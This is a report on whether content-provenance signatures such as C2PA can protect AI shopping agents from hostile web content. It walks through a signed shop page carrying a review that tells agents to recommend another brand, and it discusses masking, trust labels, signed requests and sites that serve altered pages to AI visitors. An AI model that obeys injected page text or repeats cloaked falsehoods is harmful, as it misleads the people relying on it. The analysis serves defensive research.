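C2PA's conformance programme had passed 54 products from 31 companies by May 14, 2026, 11 months after it opened, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA also reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but that is a count of organisations by a body promoting its own standard. The conformance figure is better evidence of working tools, though it leaves out companies that use the standard without being assessed.

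Most of the adopters IPTC lists work with pictures and video. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts, Google's Pixel phones support provenance records, and OpenAI and Adobe attach them to AI-generated content. In October, *Content Credentials*, from the UK's Government Communications, began describing a trial. A shopping agent mainly reads text, so none of this gives it much to check.

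Provenance records often disappear when people copy content. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" as causes. Reliable counts of lost records are hard to find. Even sites that use the records can lose them. IPTC found that LinkedIn shows a Content Credentials icon on a signed image but serves a copy without the record. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real.

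C2PA deals with lost provenance records by adding an invisible watermark to the content or storing a fingerprint of it, so that software can find the record in a database. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) finds that watermarks survive more changes than attached records do. IPTC warns that both watermarks and fingerprints sometimes lead to missed or false matches.

### A correctly signed page with a hostile review

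Suppose the stroller shop signs its page correctly and adds a statement of its identity, and the page includes the review in which the stranger tells agents to recommend another brand.

When the parent's agent opens the page, the TLS certificate matches the shop's domain. The operator's software finds the record and computes the page's hash, which matches the value the shop signed. The certificates trace back to the right lists. Every check correctly passes, because the review was on the page when the shop signed it and nobody has changed the page since. The software then gives the page's text to the model, and the review is as dangerous as it would be on an unsigned page.

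A stranger's review on a shop's signed page could be more dangerous if the operator has trained the model to give signed pages more weight, because the review would benefit from the shop's reputation. The operator also has to check the signature before filtering out the review, because the page won't match its signature once the review is deleted.

The shop has done nothing dishonest, because its signature means that it published the page, not that it vouches for every contributor. C2PA distinguishes "created" assertions, which come from the signer, from "gathered" ones, which the signer passes on from elsewhere. This distinction could help, but the labels apply to statements in the record, such as a caption, and not to separate passages of the page.

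### Would it help to sign each review?

If reviewers signed their reviews, an agent could check that the shop hadn't turned a one-star review into a five-star one. It could also see that one person had praised 40 products in a day. Other shops could refuse reviews from anyone caught posting prompt injections. But a signed review can still be false or contain instructions, and an attacker can buy an account with a clean history. Signatures also wouldn't reveal bad reviews the shop had deleted.

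C2PA's format isn't well suited to web pages with several contributors. A page can have only one record, and its hash covers the whole page. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, the companion specification for naming people and organisations, requires exactly one party to sign each identity statement. Several contributors could perhaps add statements to one record, but each would be signing a statement about the whole page and would presumably have to sign again whenever anything on it changed, such as a price.

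Someone would also have to give keys to millions of reviewers. IPTC estimates that a publisher's identity certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, which no customer will pay to review a stroller. The shop could manage keys for its customers, but then it could sign anything in their names, so the agent would still have to trust the shop. A company such as Google or Apple could use the accounts people already have, but it could then track what they review. It would be much cheaper for the shop to mark which parts of the page came from other people, without identifying them.

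### Hiding untrusted parts of the page

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which the site labels every part of a page that it can't vouch for, including reviews, comments and listings from other companies. The agent's software replaces those parts with placeholders such as "review", so the agent sees the site's own text and buttons but none of the third-party text.

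If the agent needs something from a review, it queries a second model that can do nothing except answer. The answer can only be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list the agent has supplied, so it can't pass on an instruction from the review. For example, the query might be whether a reviewer reports a broken wheel, and the answer might be "yes". The arrangement resembles CaMeL's, but the agent can still look at the page as it works, so it can handle an unexpected button.

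The researchers built ten websites, including a shop, a bank and a forum, and gave three leading models 100 tasks. The models did about as well with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, strengthened versions of the WASP attacks all failed. On a working copy of GitLab, a code-hosting site, masked agents failed some tasks that required a passage of text, such as reporting what feature someone had requested. They recovered when the researchers let the second model return text that the user had approved.

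Labelling took little work, with 15 to 30 rules per site covering all the untrusted parts of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. For sites that don't label anything, the researchers had a model infer the labels from the page's structure, with all the text removed. They report that it missed none of the untrusted element types on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. Those misses matter because an attacker needs only one unlabelled place to post.

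The guarantee also depends on an honest site owner. A shop could label an injection as its own text, and the agent would read it. Even with honest labels, an attacker might make the second model misreport what a review says. The software limits the damage by having the second model read each review separately, so one review can't change how it reads the others. But a seller could still make a bad stroller look popular by posting a hundred fake reviews.

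Nikolić and colleagues want websites and standards bodies to adopt such labels. This is still a proposal, and their main tests used labels they had written themselves.

### Labels and signatures inside the model's input

Other researchers label text after it has left the page. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) divides the model's input into blocks for the system, the user, documents and the web, each with a fixed note on how far to trust it. The software marks the blocks with a random string so that text on a page can't convincingly imitate a new block. Automatic tuning of the wording raised the share of attacks the model resisted to 98.3%, from 81% with one starting version. Protection still isn't guaranteed, because the model reads the hostile text and has to follow the label.

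*Prompt Fencing* (2025) labels each piece of input with its type and trust rating, then signs a hash of the content and label together. Changing a review's rating from "untrusted" to "trusted" would invalidate the signature. *A2AS* (2025) proposes a similar check using hashes, so that software can reject altered input before the model processes it. In both designs, ordinary software can verify the label, but this doesn't ensure that the model will follow it.

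Signatures can also establish what the user asked for. In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026), the parent's request carries a signature, and each instruction that an agent derives from it includes the signature of the one before. Software can then trace a request to "search for strollers" back to the parent, and each step can only narrow the permissions it inherited. This could help when one agent passes work to another, where CaMeL's protection can fail. But an agent misled by a review can still sign a bad instruction. The paper also suggests having a model score how far each instruction has drifted from the original request, which again relies on a judgement that can be wrong.

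Operators could also use lists of trusted publishers. Nikolić and colleagues suggest applying their method to approved domains and relying on weaker defences elsewhere. They cite an estimate that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, so a short list could cover many visits. IPTC's list could confirm that an article came from a recognised news organisation, but IPTC does not judge the quality or truth of what its members publish. No published test shows how much either kind of list would protect a shopping agent.

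### Pages that differ for agents and people

A site can also send agents a different page from the one people see. In 2025, researchers at two security companies, JFrog and SPLX, separately demonstrated sites that recognised AI visitors and served them altered content. In SPLX's demonstration, AI tools repeated false information that human visitors would not have seen. The researchers ran these tests on their own sites, so the results don't show how common the practice is.

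Some differences between what a site shows agents and what it shows people are legitimate. A shop might send agents a plain version without images because it takes less computing power to process and is easier for them to read. Since March 2025, Cloudflare has offered a tool that leads crawlers into AI-generated decoy pages if they ignore a site's rules. Search engines have long penalised sites that show crawlers one page and readers another, but there is no comparable enforcement for agents.

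A site can more easily single out an agent that identifies itself, because it doesn't have to guess who is visiting. An agent in the parent's own browser is harder to single out, and the parent can look at the same page. Operators who identify their agents therefore expose their users to a risk that operators who disguise them partly avoid.

Signing pages doesn't prevent a shop from showing agents and people different prices, since the shop can sign both versions. But the signatures could provide evidence. If an agent kept a signed page offering a stroller at $190 and a person had one from the same minute offering it at $150, the shop couldn't easily deny the difference. The agent's operator could also look for discrepancies by sending a second visitor that doesn't identify itself, but that would undermine the operator's promise to be open with sites. Independent auditors would be better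 placed to do this, though they would have to allow for differences with innocent causes, such as location and stock.

### Small sites, bad signers and anonymous writers

If agents come to prefer signed content, sites without signatures will lose readers. C2PA already advises people to treat content with missing or invalid records cautiously, and IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be "signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that because anyone can remove a record, checkers can deter removal only by treating a missing record as suspicious, so honest publishers then need records for everything. An agent answering a question about strollers could end up using a manufacturer's signed marketing page instead of an unsigned review site run by one person.

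TLS is a hopeful precedent. Many small sites went without encryption until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates in 2015, and browsers only later started warning about unencrypted pages. Proof of a domain could spread the same way because software can check it automatically. Proof of a publisher's identity is harder to make free, since someone has to examine the applicant. Operators could avoid most of the harm to unsigned sites by using a signature only as evidence in a page's favour, for example to confirm that a quotation came from a particular newspaper, and drawing no conclusion from a missing signature.

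Signers can also make mistakes. Nikon suspended signing on its Z6 III camera in 2025 because of a software flaw, and imgkey, a site that follows C2PA adoption, reports that C2PA marked the affected certificates as untrusted on its list. Revoking a certificate limits the damage from such a flaw or a stolen key, but only after somebody notices the problem. It does little to stop a shop from inventing reviews and signing them with a valid certificate. The signature might later help a customer or regulator prove what the shop published, but by then the customer would already have bought the product.

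Provenance records can also expose people. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and the suppression of speech. Masnick (2026) recounts a scenario from the human-rights group WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require C2PA-enabled software. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. Later she wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but the record attached to the footage could identify her.

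IPTC replies that nobody has to include identifying information, and that a news organisation can verify a source privately and then publish under its own signature. It recommends that publishers remove all earlier records first, because many tools don't yet properly support deleting only the sensitive parts. Removing the records protects the source but discards the evidence of how the footage was made, so readers have to rely on the publisher's word. A shop could similarly vouch for reviewers by confirming that they bought the stroller without naming them. A writer with no newspaper or shop to vouch for them would have to publish unsigned, and would be among the first to disappear from agents' answers if operators treated unsigned pages as suspect.
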